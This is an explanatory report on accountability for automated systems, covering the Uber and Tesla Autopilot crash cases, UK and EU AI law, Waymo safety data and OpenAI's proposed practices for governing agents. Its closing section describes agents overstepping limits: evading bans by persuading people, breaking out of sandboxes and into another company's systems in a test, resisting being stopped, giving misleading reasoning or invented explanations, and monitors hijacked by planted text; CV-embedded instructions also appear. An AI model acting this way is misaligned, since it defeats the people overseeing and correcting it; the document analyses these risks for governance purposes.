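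Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks. In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury indicted Vasquez, the only person charged, for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

### The moral crumple zone

Vasquez was in what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how people blame a failure on a human who had only limited control over an automated system. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but here the nearest human takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after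 its autopilot disconnected and the pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at that altitude, had to take over in a confusing situation.

Her argument rests partly on how supervising a machine affects attention. People are poor at watching for rare failures, and they get worse at it as the machine becomes more reliable. People who have to approve a long series of actions by software agents have the same problem. A company that assigns someone this task can expect lapses in attention, and it can either design the system to allow for them or blame the person when they happen.

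Vasquez only partly fits the description. It was her job to stop the car, she could have done so, and she could have put her phone away. But Elish's argument does not depend on her being innocent. Uber decided how many people sat in the car, how the software responded when it was unsure about a hazard, and whether anyone reviewed the videos. The criminal courts dealt with only one of the failures the NTSB identified.

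### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S. He was using Autopilot, a Level 2 system that steers within the lane and controls the car's speed. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing next to it. Benavides Leon died and Angulo was severely injured.

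Tesla's manual restricted the steering feature to highways and limited-access roads with a fully attentive driver. The crash happened at the end of a two-lane rural road, where the software still let drivers use the feature. The car capped its cruise control at 45 mph off the highway, according to the pretrial evidence set out in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). The software could therefore tell highways from other roads, but Tesla used this ability only to limit speed.

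McGee had overridden the cap by pressing the accelerator. About 66 seconds before the crash, a dashboard message warned him that cruise control would not brake. Autopilot kept steering until 1.65 seconds before impact, when it shut down with a visual alert. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it did not sound an alarm or brake. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had switched off the emergency braking.

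McGee admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, about 11 seconds before reaching it at his speed. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that the car's data showed it detected a vehicle at about 170 feet and a pedestrian at 116 feet, less than two seconds before impact. An attentive driver would have had far more time to react than the software did.

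Tesla also had evidence that McGee was not attentive. Autopilot sounded a warning when it detected no hands on the wheel, and after repeated warnings it locked him out, which Tesla calls a strikeout. He had 23 strikeouts in three months. According to the court's order, he often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and continued with Autopilot on. On the day of the crash, he had already received one strikeout and was one warning short of another. Tesla's systems recorded all this, but the company did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

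The victims sued McGee separately and settled with him. Before their case against Tesla went to trial, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claims for defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation (Fortune, 2025). The jury heard claims for defective design and failure to warn. Tesla's motion to overturn the verdict lists three alleged design defects: Autopilot worked on roads it was not designed for, it did too little to make drivers pay attention, and its emergency braking covered only objects in the car's lane (Tesla, 2025). None of these allegations required anyone to explain how Autopilot's neural networks process an image.

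In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It valued the loss to Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, and the loss to Angulo at $70 million, according to Tesla's motion. Tesla's share of the compensation is based on its share of the fault (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026).

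| | Loss found by the jury | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's family | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | | $200 million |

The punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, make up more than four-fifths of the roughly $243 million total. The victims were bystanders, which also mattered. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that a driver who sued Tesla and was assigned the same share of fault would have received nothing in most states, because that share was so large.

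#### Warnings and restrictions

Tesla argued mainly that a Level 2 driver decides when to use the system and is responsible for what it does. It called McGee's driving reckless and argued that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash. McGee testified that he knew it was his job to stop at stop signs, but that he expected the car to avoid hitting a parked vehicle. He therefore understood the general rule better than the limits of the technology.

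The plaintiffs answered that Tesla could have enforced the limits it had written into the manual. Insurance Journal's *Tesla Failed to Stop Autopilot Misuse, Safety Expert Testifies* (2025) reports that Mary "Missy" Cummings, an engineering professor who testified for them, told the jury that other carmakers already used geofencing, software that blocks a feature outside approved roads. The NTSB had recommended similar safeguards to Tesla and five other carmakers after a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal, argues that such features were not customary in the industry in 2019 and that consumers did not expect them. Both accounts could be accurate, since some carmakers can use a safeguard before it becomes customary.

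Under Florida law, a design is judged by what an ordinary consumer would expect and by whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk, given the technology available when the product was made. The brief's objection is strongest for the third alleged defect, because braking for objects outside the lane could have led to more braking for hazards that were not there, risking a collision from behind. Geofencing does not carry that risk, and it makes the feature less useful only on roads where Tesla told people not to use it.

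Causation was the weaker part of the plaintiffs' case. Their experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone in a car without Autopilot, and that a geofence would not have stopped him from speeding. Cummings believed that McGee had relied on the car to make up for his inattention, and that the longer lockouts Tesla introduced in a later recall would probably have kept him from using Autopilot that day. Nobody could test either claim, and a jury had to decide whether McGee would more likely than not have kept his eyes on the road if the car had not been steering itself.

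#### What Tesla told the public

Autopilot's name and marketing influenced what consumers would expect of it. Tesla had claimed in a video that "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons." Two days before the crash, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, argued that monitoring the driver would not help much once the system was much more reliable than a human. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, later concluded that the name could lead drivers to trust the system too much. It also criticised Autopilot for taking so much control with such weak checks on the driver.

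The evidence that this marketing misled McGee in particular was thin. He said Musk's statements had not affected his decision to buy the car, though he had probably watched videos on Tesla's website or elsewhere. Cummings had no study showing that the name confused drivers. A survey Tesla commissioned in Germany found that 47 of 675 drivers, or 7%, thought the car could drive itself. That share is small, but among hundreds of thousands of owners it would mean many people with a dangerous belief.

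#### The missing crash data

Within moments of the crash, the car sent Tesla a "collision snapshot", a file with its camera and sensor data. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, as programmed. Thadani and Siddiqui cite a Tesla engineer's testimony that someone at the company had probably deleted the central copy too. For years Tesla told the plaintiffs that it did not have the data.

In 2024 the plaintiffs recovered the car's Autopilot computer from the Florida Highway Patrol and hired a hacker known for extracting data from wrecked Teslas. Within minutes of opening a copy of the computer's contents, he found the file and confirmation that Tesla had received it. Tesla later acknowledged that the data had been on its servers all along. Its lawyer called the company "clumsy" and denied any attempt to hide evidence. Bloom did not find enough evidence that the failure was intentional,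 but ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs of retrieving the data.

Tesla's lawyer said the video reconstructed from the recovered data showed that McGee would have had time to react, while the plaintiffs said it showed that the car detected people ahead and did not warn him. Without the data, the jury would have had little basis for judging either claim. Such a record is much less useful if only the company being sued can read it.

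#### After the verdict

Tesla asked Bloom to reject the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the award. It argued that the dispute over the data and Musk's statements had turned the jury against it, and that Florida law capped punitive damages at about $128 million, three times its share of the compensation. Bloom refused in February 2026. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) quotes her finding that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict.

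Tesla appealed the verdict to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. The plaintiffs defended it there in September 2026 (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). In November, Tesla again asked the court to throw it out, arguing that McGee's recklessness, not a defect in the car, had caused the crash (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026). The appeal was still undecided then, so the case is not yet a settled precedent. Even if the verdict stands, another jury could divide the fault differently on similar facts.

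### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain has tried to settle this division before a crash happens. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government authorises a vehicle as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without a human monitoring it. The safety principles behind that decision must aim for driving at least as safe as that of a careful and competent human. Each authorised vehicle needs an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the carmaker or software developer, which must show that it has the money and competence to take responsibility for how the vehicle drives. Regulators can fine this entity or suspend the authorisation. Withholding safety information from regulators or giving them false information can be a crime, with heavier penalties if someone dies as a result.

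Some authorised vehicles will still need a person who can take over, known in the Act as the user-in-charge. While the system is driving, she cannot be prosecuted for offences arising from how the car is driven, such as speeding or running a red light. She remains responsible for matters such as insurance and the condition of the car, and must stay fit to drive.

The user-in-charge loses her immunity, and is answerable as a driver again, when she takes control or when the time allowed by a takeover request runs out. The request must be noticeable and give her enough time to prepare. The car must drive itself during that time and respond safely if she doesn't. She therefore has one defined duty, to respond to the request, instead of having to watch constantly, as Uber expected Vasquez to do. If a vehicle has no user-in-charge, a licensed operator is responsible for overseeing it.

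Compensation is handled separately, under an earlier law. The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer pay the victim when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, so the victim does not have to wait for companies to settle whose software failed. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, including the manufacturer. In the EU, strict liability for defective software will support similar claims from December 2026.

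The Act would not have given McGee immunity, because a Level 2 system needs constant monitoring and could not be authorised. Under the Act, companies will commit an offence if they market an unauthorised vehicle in a way likely to make people think it can drive itself, and the government can reserve particular terms for authorised vehicles. A driver who misuses a properly marketed Level 2 system will still be responsible, even if the system is easy to misuse.

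Most of this is not yet in operation. The Act became law in May 2024, and the government has aimed to implement it fully in the second half of 2027. In June 2025 it announced that a permit scheme for small commercial services without safety drivers would start earlier than planned, in spring 2026. How much the Act achieves will depend on the detailed rules, especially those on how long a user-in-charge has to respond and how the government measures the standard of a careful and competent driver.

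### How often driverless cars crash

A driverless taxi has nobody in the driver's seat to take over or to blame, so its safety record belongs to the system and the company that runs it. The largest published record comes from Waymo, a sister company of Google. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025), written entirely by Waymo researchers, covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, up to January 2025.

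They counted crashes of each kind per million miles, regardless of fault, and compared these rates with rates for human drivers from police records. They restricted the human figures to similar roads in the same areas and adjusted for injury crashes not reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. By September 2025, Waymo's published total had reached 127 million miles, with similar reductions.

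The comparison has several weaknesses. Waymo has to report even minor crashes, while the human rate depends on an estimate of how many go unreported. That matters less for serious injuries, which police usually record, but they are so rare that a few more would noticeably change the percentage. The human benchmark also includes old cars and drunk drivers, so it does not show how Waymo compares with a sober person in a new car. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), from the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, addressed part of this problem by comparing liability claims from 25.3 million Waymo miles with those for newer human-driven cars. Waymo still had about 90% fewer injury claims. Waymo employees worked on both studies, but the difference is so large that these weaknesses are unlikely to explain all of it.

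The figures cannot yet establish much about deaths. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet would need about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower. Even a safe fleet may not go that far without a death, because other drivers can crash into it. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. The results also do not apply to another company's system, or to Waymo's own cars in snow or on roads they have not driven before.

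A low average can also hide a fault that every car in the fleet shares. In May 2025 Waymo recalled the software of 1,212 cars because they were prone to hitting gates, chains and similar barriers. In December 2025 it issued another recall for more than 3,000 cars that sometimes drove past school buses that had stopped with their lights flashing. Austin's school district had noticed these violations through its bus cameras, and it continued to record them after Waymo first updated the software. None had injured a child, so they would not have appeared in a count of injury crashes.

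## The EU AI Act: duties tied to an intended purpose

A carmaker's operational design domain and a medical device's label both limit a system to the uses its maker has prepared it for. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, applies the same idea to AI in general. The developer, which the Act calls the provider, must state what its system is for. That statement largely determines what the developer must test and what the deployer may do with the system.

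The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a law known as the Digital Omnibus. The law firm Osborne Clarke combines the two laws in a marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Act's most detailed duties, those for "high-risk" systems, do not apply yet.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of developers of general-purpose models |
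| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission's powers to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in listed fields, such as hiring and education |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The two high-risk dates were originally August 2026 and August 2027. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states that were slow to set up the necessary authorities.

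Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. One sale exempts every later copy of the same model. A hiring tool first sold in November 2027 could therefore stay exempt for years. Drift would not end the exemption, because the design would be the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

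### How a purpose makes a system high-risk

The Act defines intended purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", including the context and conditions of use. Advertisements and sales statements count as evidence of that purpose, along with the instructions and technical documentation. A developer therefore can't rely on a narrow manual if its advertising promises more, as Tesla's critics say it did with Autopilot. (The Act leaves cars mostly to the EU's separate vehicle rules.)

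A system can be high-risk because of the field it is meant for. Annex III of the Act lists these fields, including education, employment, credit, law enforcement and border control. In employment, it covers systems intended to filter job applications or evaluate candidates. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Article 26 Deployer Obligations and What Enterprises Must Do*, a compliance vendor's guide, gives CV screening and interview scoring as typical examples.

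A system is also high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside safety assessment. Diagnostic software such as IDx-DR would normally qualify. The Omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude software that only adds convenience or efficiency. But software whose failure would endanger people still counts, whatever purpose the developer gives it.

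Some systems in the listed fields are exempt from the high-risk duties because they pose no significant risk. A system may qualify, for instance, if it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for a human assessment. A developer that relies on this exemption must document its reasons and register the system. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, which means automatically evaluating personal characteristics such as someone's likely performance at work.

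"Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use outside the intended purpose that a developer could expect from ordinary human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The possibility of misuse does not usually make a system high-risk, but if the system is high-risk for another reason, the developer has to plan for such misuse. For example, the developer of a tool that ranks job applicants can foresee that busy recruiters will read only the top 20 applications, even if instructed to read them all.

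### Testing for the stated purpose

Article 9 requires the developer of a high-risk system to manage the system's risks throughout its life. The developer must identify the risks of the intended use and estimate how serious they are, in that use and under foreseeable misuse. It must reduce them through design as far as is technically feasible, add controls for those it cannot eliminate, and give deployers the information they need. It must also update the analysis with data from actual use. The remaining risk must be acceptable, but the Act does not define how much risk is acceptable.

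The developer must choose measures and "probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose, then test the system against them before release. The Act sets no general pass mark. For the insurer's claim sorter, a developer might choose an error rate below 1% with 95% confidence. Article 10 requires the test data to be sufficiently representative of the people and setting the system is meant for, which would rule out testing the sorter on household claims alone.

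Tests for discrimination need more data. Suppose a hiring tool shortlists 20% of one group of applicants, and the developer wants an 80% chance of noticing if it shortlists only 15% of another. If the developer accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, the usual approximation for the number of applicants it needs from each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.85) / (0.20 − 0.15)² ≈ 903.

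Few employers receive that many comparable applications for one job, but a developer with many customers could collect them. The gap might also reflect real differences in qualifications. A simpler test is to submit the same application twice, changing only the name. The test requires no knowledge of how the model works, but it would miss a tool that penalises career breaks, which are more common among women.

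### What the developer hands over

Article 13 requires the developer to supply instructions that state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. Where appropriate, the instructions must also state how well the system performs for particular groups of people. The deployer's duties in Article 26 largely correspond to what the developer supplies.

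| The developer supplies | The deployer must |
|---|---|
| Instructions for use | Follow them, and monitor the system on that basis |
| Specifications for input data, where appropriate | Ensure that the data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative |
| Oversight measures, either built in or for the deployer to carry out | Assign people who have the competence, training, authority and support to use them |
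| Automatic logging | Keep the logs it controls, normally for at least six months |

The deployer must suspend use and inform the authorities and the developer or distributor if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed. It must also report serious incidents immediately, starting with the developer. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. An employer must tell workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system on those workers.

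These duties would have addressed some of the failures in earlier cases. Hospitals using the Epic Sepsis Model, for example, would have had a duty to monitor the model and a formal statement of its accuracy, though the statement's usefulness would still have depended on how well Epic defined sepsis.

The logs must help people detect risks and monitor the system in use. For most systems, the Act lets the developer choose what to record. It sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as searching a database for a face. Those logs must show when someone used the system, which database it searched, which input produced a match and who checked the result.

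Where relevant, the instructions must explain how the deployer can collect and interpret the logs. This would help with a problem in *Benavides*, where only Tesla could readily read the crash data. But the Act gives access to deployers and regulators, not directly to injured people, who have to seek compensation under other laws, as *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) explains. The six-month minimum for keeping logs may also be too short for them, since the plaintiffs in *Benavides* recovered the crash data five years after the crash.

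### What an overseer has to understand

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
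- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

None of this requires mechanistic understanding. A recruiter can know that a tool underrates candidates with career breaks, and correct for it, without knowing which computations cause the error. Article 13 requires enough transparency for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The developer also has to supply information that helps explain the output, but only "where applicable".

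Annex IV requires the developer's technical documentation to describe the system's general logic, what the system optimises for and "the relevance of the different parameters". A developer can explain each weight in a points score that has ten of them, but nobody can explain each parameter in a neural network that has billions. The Act does not ban such networks from high-risk uses. In practice, the developer can describe the network's design and training, but not how it produces each output.

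People affected by a high-risk system also have a right to an explanation. Under Article 86, as summarised in Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a deployer that bases an individual decision on a system in the Annex III fields must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An employer could meet this duty by telling a rejected applicant that a screening tool's score kept her off the shortlist and which job requirements she did not meet. The employer would not have to explain how the network computed the score.

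Some researchers want a stricter standard. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) describe "meaningful human control", an idea from the debate about autonomous weapons. It requires people to understand how an AI system makes decisions and to have effective ways to intervene. They argue that people can't intervene effectively without that understanding. They also acknowledge that the idea has no universally accepted definition, which makes it difficult to write into law.

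The recruiter in the example above could intervene effectively because somebody had tested the tool on applicants with career breaks. Without that test, she might never have noticed the fault. Mechanistic understanding could reveal faults that nobody thought to test for, which is an advantage of the stricter standard over the Act's duties. But that standard would also rule out many systems that perform well in thorough tests, such as IDx-DR.

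### Whether people catch the errors

The main criticism of the Act's oversight rules is that people often fail to catch a machine's mistakes, even when that is their job. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies from various governments and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. Requiring a human reviewer can then make a flawed system look acceptable and shift the blame from the institution to the reviewer. Elish made a similar point about the moral crumple zone.

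*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested this in hiring by having 528 people choose candidates for 16 occupations, in some cases with recommendations from a simulated AI. The researchers matched the résumés for quality and used names and group memberships to indicate race. Without AI, or with an AI that had no racial preference, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured that group too, up to 90% of the time. In some conditions, the AI's bias influenced even people who thought its recommendations were poor.

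The 90% figure is the highest the researchers found. Because the candidates were similarly qualified, participants may also have seen little reason to disagree with the AI. A professional recruiter might be more careful when one candidate is clearly better. But hiring often involves choosing between similar candidates, and a small bias repeated across thousands of such choices could exclude many people.

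Article 26 requires competent overseers, but expertise only partly protects against automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists were correct about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were correct 82% and about 45% of the time, respectively.

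The Act does not depend on oversight alone. Under Article 14, oversight deals in particular with risks that remain after the developer has met its other duties, including those on data and testing. The hiring experiment supports this approach, because participants who used an unbiased AI chose without bias. Testing for discrimination before release would therefore protect applicants better than telling recruiters to be sceptical.

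Deployers can also test the overseers. An employer could occasionally insert applications with a deliberately wrong score and count how many the recruiter corrects. If she corrects all of 60 random test cases, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 5% on her miss rate for that kind of error. The Act does not explicitly require such a test, although passing one would be good evidence that oversight is effective. Green argues that institutions should have to show that their proposed oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

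This reply is convincing for errors the developer or deployer knows how to look for. For other errors, the human overseer may be the last safeguard, and the experiments suggest it is a weak one.

### When a deployer becomes the provider

Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, modifies it substantially, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system in a way that makes it high-risk. It then takes on the developer's duties. An update does not count as a substantial modification if the developer planned for it in the original assessment and the purpose stays the same, much like a change the FDA has approved in advance.

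Suppose a logistics company buys a text summariser that a software firm makes and sells for condensing reports and emails. The firm has tested whether the summaries are faithful to the originals. This purpose is not high-risk, so the company has few duties beyond taking some measures to support its staff's understanding of AI.

The personnel department then starts using the summariser on CVs, and a recruiter reads each summary next to the original. This is a borderline case because the software now has a role in hiring, but it may only be preparing material for a human assessment, which could keep it outside the high-risk rules.

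Next, someone in the department tells the summariser to score each applicant out of 100 and list the best first. The system now evaluates candidates, which is a high-risk purpose in Annex III. The exemption for preparatory work no longer applies, because the scores amount to profiling. On a natural reading of Article 25, the company has changed the system's purpose and become its provider, even though it has altered only a prompt. The Commission has to issue guidelines on the article, which could clarify such cases.

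If the company began doing this after 2 December 2027, it would need to:

- assess the risks, including that recruiters will read only the top of the list
- test the rankings, and not only the summaries, on representative applications
- protect the tool against applicants who hide instructions to the model in their CVs
- record the scores and any changes the recruiters make to them
- write the technical documentation, assess and declare that the system complies with the Act, and register it
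- tell applicants that it is using the system.

Testing the rankings would be the hardest part. The software firm's tests do not show whether a high score identifies a good applicant, so the company needs a standard for judging that. It could ask several experienced recruiters to rank past applications without seeing the scores, then compare their rankings with the tool's. If the recruiters disagreed among themselves, the company would have no clear standard. Comparing the scores with past hiring decisions would be easier, but a tool that repeated the company's old prejudices would do well on that test.

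Once the company becomes the provider, the original firm no longer has that role for that system, but it must still supply documentation, details of known limitations and technical access. The Omnibus spelled out this duty and added fines for breaking it. The duty does not apply if the firm has clearly stated that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system. The company would then have all the duties of a provider but no right under this rule to the information it needs to fulfil them.

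Another paragraph of the same article requires a provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and access that the provider needs, and it does not contain the same opt-out. It is unclear whether this obliges a supplier to help a customer that has used its product in a way the supplier forbade. It would be much simpler for the company to buy a tool that its developer sells and tests for ranking applicants. The company would then be only a deployer.

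### Models without a single purpose

The summariser probably runs on a general-purpose model, which another company may have developed for many uses, such as writing, translation and programming. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha notes in her introduction to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* that the first draft of the Act did not cover such models. Lawmakers added rules for them after generative AI spread rapidly.

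Article 53 requires the developer of a general-purpose model to give companies that build on it enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties under the Act. Annex XII sets out the minimum:

- the tasks the model is meant for and the kinds of systems it can be part of
- the acceptable use policy and the licence
- the model's architecture and number of parameters
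- the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- the technical requirements for integrating the model
- where applicable, the type and origin of the training data.

Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from this duty unless the model poses a "systemic risk".

Unlike the instructions for a high-risk system, this list does not include a tested level of accuracy for a particular use. The model's developer could hardly provide one, because a model that summarises reports well may rank applicants badly, and customers will find uses the developer has not thought of. Without a fixed use, the developer also cannot say which inputs are representative or what counts as an error. It can foresee more kinds of misuse than it could ever test.

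The Act therefore leaves much of the testing to whoever gives the model a particular purpose. That makes sense, since an employer knows its jobs and applicants better than the model's developer does. But the employer usually has less technical expertise and cannot change how the model was trained. It may also not realise that it has taken on a provider's duties.

For the most capable models, lawmakers added duties that depend on capability, whatever the developer says the model is for. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour, and must reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

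The Omnibus departs from intended purpose in another way. From 2 December 2026 it bans the sale of AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban also covers any system whose design makes such output reasonably foreseeable and reproducible, unless the developer has adequate safeguards. The developer of an image generator therefore cannot avoid the ban by declaring an innocent purpose. Lawmakers could write this rule because they could specify the harmful output in advance, which is harder to do for bad advice or insecure code.

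The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require the developer to reduce risks or withdraw the model from the market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission's AI Office also supervises most AI systems whose developer, or another company in the same group, made the underlying model. It can inspect the developer's premises and order the developer to explain the system and give access to it. If the logistics company builds its ranking tool on another company's model, a national authority supervises the tool and the Commission supervises the model.

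## General-purpose models: developers' practices, usage rules and contracts

The AI Act leaves much of the testing of general-purpose models to the companies that build on them. Dividing the work between developer and customer is harder when the model runs an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks using tools such as a browser or a payment account. In December 2023, when agents could do little reliably, OpenAI published a proposal for who should do what. Developers have since answered many of the same questions in their usage rules and contracts, and the contracts leave most of the risk with the customer.

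### OpenAI's proposal of 2023

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, divides responsibility among the developer, the deployer and the user. In this scheme, the deployer also builds the product that runs on the model. In the paper's main example, a user outside Japan asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund.

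The developer could have made the model better at following the user's wishes. The deployer could have made the agent ask before paying, and the user could have refused to let an unreliable system spend her money. Even the airline could have required a human to confirm the purchase. Each can therefore blame the others, and the blame may fall on a party that could not reasonably have prevented the mistake.

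Shavit and colleagues want "at least one human entity" to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes. The entity can be a person or a company, but not the AI system alone. They reason that a party that expects to answer for harm has an incentive to prevent it, and they want accountability to reduce harm as efficiently as possible. They propose that society agree on basic practices for each party, so that after an accident people can see who didn't follow them. This resembles negligence, but they don't recommend a particular liability rule. They offer seven practices as a starting point for lawmakers, courts and companies that negotiate contracts.

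### The seven practices

The deployer or the user should first test whether the agent is suitable for the task. One company that built a troubleshooting agent on OpenAI's GPT-4 tested its information gathering, calculations and reasoning separately. Good results on each part do not show that the agent can combine them, and in a long task even rare errors add up. If each step succeeds with probability r, independently of the others, and any failed step ruins the task, the chance of completing n steps is rⁿ. At 99% reliability per step, 100 steps give

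0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, or about 37%.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | less than 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent can fail at no more than about one step in 950 if it is to complete a 100-step task nine times out of ten. By the rule of three, supporting that figure with 95% confidence would take about 2,850 steps without an error. Real agents can do better than this calculation suggests if they notice and repair their mistakes. An agent that is 99% reliable at each step and repairs half of its errors would complete about 61% of its 100-step tasks.

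The formula also gives all failures equal weight, although a failed web search does far less harm than an unwanted plane ticket. Shavit and colleagues suggest that deployers who cannot test every subtask could prioritize risky actions such as payments. They found few better options than testing the whole agent in conditions close to real use, and admit that such tests will miss rare, unanticipated events.

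The second practice is to limit what the agent can do and require approval for important actions. The deployer or the user can set these limits, and the developer can build some into the model. A deployer can also make the agent stop after a set time until a human reauthorises it. But people who must approve many actions quickly may stop thinking about each one, and they may not know enough to judge it. An agent could also get around a ban by emailing someone and persuading them to take the banned action. Shavit and colleagues recommend restricting the agent's network access and running it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. They doubted that existing sandboxes could contain highly capable agents, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test.

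Developers are mainly responsible for the third practice, which is to give agents sensible default behaviour. An agent could assume that users prefer not to spend money, choose the least disruptive way to reach a goal, and ask when it is unsure what the user wants. But frequent questions make an agent tiresome to use and may require private information. It is also unclear how far a developer is responsible for default behaviour in a product it did not anticipate.

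Fourth, the deployer should make the agent's activity legible by giving the user a record of its actions and, where possible, its written reasoning. A user who saw the agent comparing flights could stop it before it bought one. Written reasoning can be too long to read, and it can mislead because models do not always rely on it. An agent asked afterwards why it did something may invent an explanation. Shavit and colleagues mentioned examining the model's internal activity as an alternative but considered those methods immature.

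Since few users have time to read long logs, the deployer or the user can have a second AI system monitor the first. Suppose an agent attempts a harmful action once in 1,000 tasks and the monitor misses one harmful action in ten. If the two fail independently, a harmful action gets through once in 10,000 tasks. But text an attacker plants to hijack the agent may also hijack the monitor, particularly if the two models had similar training. Monitoring with the same model may double the running cost, while a cheaper model may miss more harmful actions. The deployer may also have to keep sensitive records of what users do.

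The sixth practice, attributability, means making each agent traceable to the person or company behind it. Each agent could carry a unique identifier, and a bank could require it before accepting a payment. Criminals would have a strong incentive to forge identifiers. Identifiers also wouldn't protect people who never had a chance to ask for one, such as the victim of a hacker whose agent helped them break in.

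Finally, someone must be able to stop the agent. The deployer should ensure that the user can always do so, the developer can train the model not to resist being stopped, and the company that runs the computers can act as a backup. The user must also be able to stop any other agents that the first one has started. Stopping an agent halfway can cause problems. For example, an agent arranging a five-person meeting may have invited only two people when the user stops it. Shavit and colleagues suggest that it prepare a message to those two before it starts, but such fallbacks become harder to design as tasks grow more complex.

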